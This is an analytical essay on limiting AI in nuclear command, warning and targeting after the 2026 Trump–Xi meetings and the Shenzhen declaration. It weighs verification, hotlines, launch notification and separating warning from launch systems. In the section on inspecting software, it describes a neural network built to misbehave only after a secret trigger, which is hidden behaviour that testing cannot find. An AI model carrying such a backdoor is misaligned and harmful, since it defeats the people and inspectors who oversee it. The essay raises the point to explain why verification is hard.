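American policy towards China became a little more cooperative in September 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Washington. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

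Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from the interview. In the first, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI may not be autonomous for "major military actions", and in the third, nobody launches a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

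The first rule would apply to a single drone choosing a single target, while the third would require only one approval at the start of a campaign, after which software could choose every target. During Operation Epic Fury, that would have meant one human decision for 13,000 targets. Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons in any of the three, though a nuclear launch would presumably count as major.

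The Chinese account is even vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, since Xi could have meant civilian AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

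Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint declaration the same day. The official English text, Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points concern UN reform, supplies of refined oil, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. In the last, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the journalist Tom Ozimek, the three governments' published versions differ mainly in the order of the names.

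The omission may have been deliberate. Before the summit, negotiators were focusing mainly on a joint limit on AI in nuclear command, according to *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti. The article relies on the South China Morning Post, so this is second-hand.

Leaders have endorsed the sentence on nuclear war before, with mixed results. Ronald Reagan used it in 1984, and he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it at Geneva in November 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles and let inspectors verify compliance. The five largest nuclear powers of the time repeated the sentence in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by WFTV, called the Shenzhen version "far from meaningful arms control"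 but "a reasonable down payment on stability".

| Commitment | Made by | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear use | Political |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political |
| Defence act, December 2024 | United States | The carrying out of the president's decision | Domestic law, worded as policy |
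| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly, with no nuclear-armed state in favour | Nuclear command, control and communications as a whole | Recommendation |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | "Major military actions", in one of Bessent's versions | Political, known from officials' remarks |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | Nothing about AI | Political |

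### Where Russia stands

Russia signed only the last of these and opposed both UN resolutions. Its published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. That would allow a president to decide in advance by switching on a system such as Perimeter, so the doctrine is a weaker rule of human control than it appears.

The doctrine also lists situations in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is the receipt of reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The doctrine sets no standard for reliability, so much depends on what Russian officers count as reliable. Another is an attack on state or military sites that would disrupt the ability of Russia's nuclear forces to respond, which could include a cyberattack on Russian command networks.

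Russian diplomats have set out a more general position in working papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They accept that people should remain in control of weapons, but want each state to decide what form that control takes and oppose a new treaty. According to Fakti, Moscow was cautious about formal limits on nuclear command for a similar reason: they could restrict its freedom of action.

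This leaves some room for agreement. Without changing its equipment, Russia could promise that a person will make any decision to launch, if it counts the officer in Perimeter's bunker as that person. It would be much less likely to describe how Perimeter works or let foreigners inspect it.

### What a rule about launching leaves out

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president could keep that promise and still act on errors that software made earlier. Suppose that a classifier mistakes a harmless event for a missile attack, a second program combines that result with other data, and a language model drafts a recommendation to retaliate. If the president reads the recommendation and gives the order, a human has still made the decision.

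Only the 2022 pledge and resolution 80/23 cover those earlier steps, and neither defines control. An officer who watches a screen is involved in the warning process even if he cannot check it. He would have more control if he had a separate source of data, enough time to consult it and the authority to reject the software's conclusion. A government could require all three and still use the software.

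Targeting is harder to regulate because the same software can have both dangerous and useful purposes. A program that finds mobile launchers in satellite images can help a country prepare a disarming strike, but it can also count launchers to check that a rival is keeping to agreed limits. With New START gone, the United States and Russia depend on their own satellites for that check. Banning such software would remove one of the few remaining ways to verify limits on missiles.

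The narrow rule is still worth having. The three powers would give up little by accepting it, and an officer or legislator could cite it if a frightened government wanted to automate its forces in a crisis. But it applies to a system that only Russia is known to have built. It does not cover warning, analysis or conventional targeting, where all three countries have reasons to want AI.

### Why inspectors would struggle with software

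Inspectors can count missiles, but a banned program can run on the same computer as a permitted one, and its owner can delete it before an inspection and copy it back afterwards.

Inspectors also couldn't rule out hidden behaviour by reading the code. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers that engineers adjust in training, and specialists can't reliably work out from those numbers everything the network will do. Inspectors could test its behaviour, but a dishonest owner could make it misbehave only after a secret signal. If that signal were a string of 64 ones and zeros, trying all 2⁶⁴ possibilities at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

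Cryptography can solve part of the problem of verifying a rival's military software. A state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of a program, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the code. On a later visit, inspectors could check that the program still matched without reading the code. But they would learn only that this copy had not changed, not whether it was safe or whether the same program was running in a bunker they had not visited.

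The host country has a stronger reason to object, because an inspection thorough enough to show what warning software does would also show how to fool it. Governments would be least willing to accept that risk in nuclear command, and Chinese officials are wary even of discussing such systems.

Lin therefore has good reason to think that binding limits on AI in nuclear systems are unlikely. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made a similar point to WFTV about the Trump–Xi guardrails. She said that the task is technically difficult, that trust is very low, and that states have little incentive to restrict themselves unless they believe their competitor will too.

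Equipment is easier to inspect than code. If a launch circuit needs two people to turn two keys, an inspector could see that it does not work when nobody turns them, though this would not rule out a second circuit. If governments ever accept inspections, they should probably begin with the hardware between the software and the weapon.

### What states can do without inspectors

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither country had to let inspectors examine its computers. A similar agreement that included China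 could also cover AI faults, such as a classifier reporting missiles that no radar can find.

A report of this kind does little to weaken deterrence if it describes what happened but not why. It would have helped in November 1979, when Brezhnev had to complain to Carter after the false alarm. The main risk is that a government admits to a fault in its warning system just when an enemy could exploit it. A government might keep quiet for that reason, so reporting would probably work better for alarms that have already ended.

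#### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. A hotline doesn't weaken either side's weapons, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could be useful if Chinese officials treat it differently. The White House described it as a channel for "SI incidents", which leaves it unclear whether a false missile warning would count. According to CBS News, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An enemy could still use a hotline to stall by claiming that a real attack was an accident. Someone could also use AI to fake a voice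 or video, so each message would need a code that the other side could check.

#### Notification

When a country announces missile tests and large exercises in advance, the other side's early-warning crews have an innocent explanation for what they see. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Announcing a launch reveals little, because the other side's satellites would detect it anyway.

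However, notification makes an unannounced launch look more like an attack. Suppose that a country announces 98% of its test launches and would disguise a real attack as an announced test 10% of the time. An announcement then lowers the odds that a launch is an attack rather than a test by a factor of about ten. The lack of one raises those odds by a factor of 45, because 90% of attacks but only 2% of tests would come without notice. These figures are invented, but they show why forgetting to announce a test can be dangerous.

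On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch. Software could help in such cases by checking each detection against a list of announced launches. It would need a rule that a missing notice alone never counts as evidence of an attack.

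#### Published test standards

A government could publish the tests its warning software must pass without publishing the software. It might require trials on missile types that are not in the software's training data, a limit on how often the software repeats another sensor's mistake, and a display that shows officers each sensor's reading separately. Foreigners could not confirm the results, but they could compare the standard with what officials say in public.

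Deterrence should weaken only slightly as long as the test data stay secret. An attacker might learn that it has to fool both a satellite and a radar, but the United States already says publicly that it relies on both. Testing takes time, but a government confident that its forces would survive an attack can wait.

#### Separation

States could also keep some functions separate, such as warning and launch. If the two systems have no electronic connection, a false warning could still frighten a president, but it couldn't launch a weapon on its own. A state that does this gets the protection whether or not other states do the same.

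Separating nuclear from conventional forces is more expensive, and China would also lose some protection for its conventional missiles if it marked which launchers were nuclear. The United States would lose less because it relies less on this kind of ambiguity.

### What if a rival cheats?

Critics of arms control often argue that the United States would keep its promises while Russia and China broke theirs. How much this matters depends on where the benefit of a measure comes from. Let *s* be the fall in the yearly risk of nuclear war that a state gets from its own restraint, even if its rival cheats. Let *r* be the further fall if the rival complies, *p* the chance that it does, and *d* the rise in risk from weaker deterrence. The measure is worthwhile if

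*s* + (*p* × *r*) > *d*

If *s* is larger than *d*, the state gains from accepting a limit even if its rival is certain to cheat. Keeping people in charge of launches probably meets this test for the United States, because a machine that could launch American weapons would endanger Americans whatever Russia did. If Russia secretly automated its own retaliation, American submarines could still deter Russia. The same reasoning applies to testing warning software properly and keeping it separate from the launch system.

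Notification and hotlines depend more on the rival's cooperation, but a country gains little by cheating on them. If it ignores the hotline, everyone is roughly where they would be without one. The exception is a false message in the first minutes of an attack, and a state can limit that danger by never dismissing what its sensors show because of a phone call alone.

This objection is strongest for AI that hunts submarines and mobile launchers. If *s* is 0.01 percentage points a year, *r* is 0.04 and *d* is 0.03, restraint is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50% likely to comply, and neither side could check whether the other was complying. Armed forces also want this software for conventional war, so a government that gave it up would lose conventional capability as well as a nuclear option.

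Rules about behaviour may be more practical here than rules about software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should act near each other, and crews could see whether the other side complied. The three powers could agree to keep underwater drones out of certain waters where missile submarines patrol. They would not catch every violation, but a state that found a foreign drone there would have evidence to show the other side. Americans who want the ability to limit damage in a nuclear war would see this as a real loss, because it would stop drones in those waters from hunting submarines that could retaliate against the United States.
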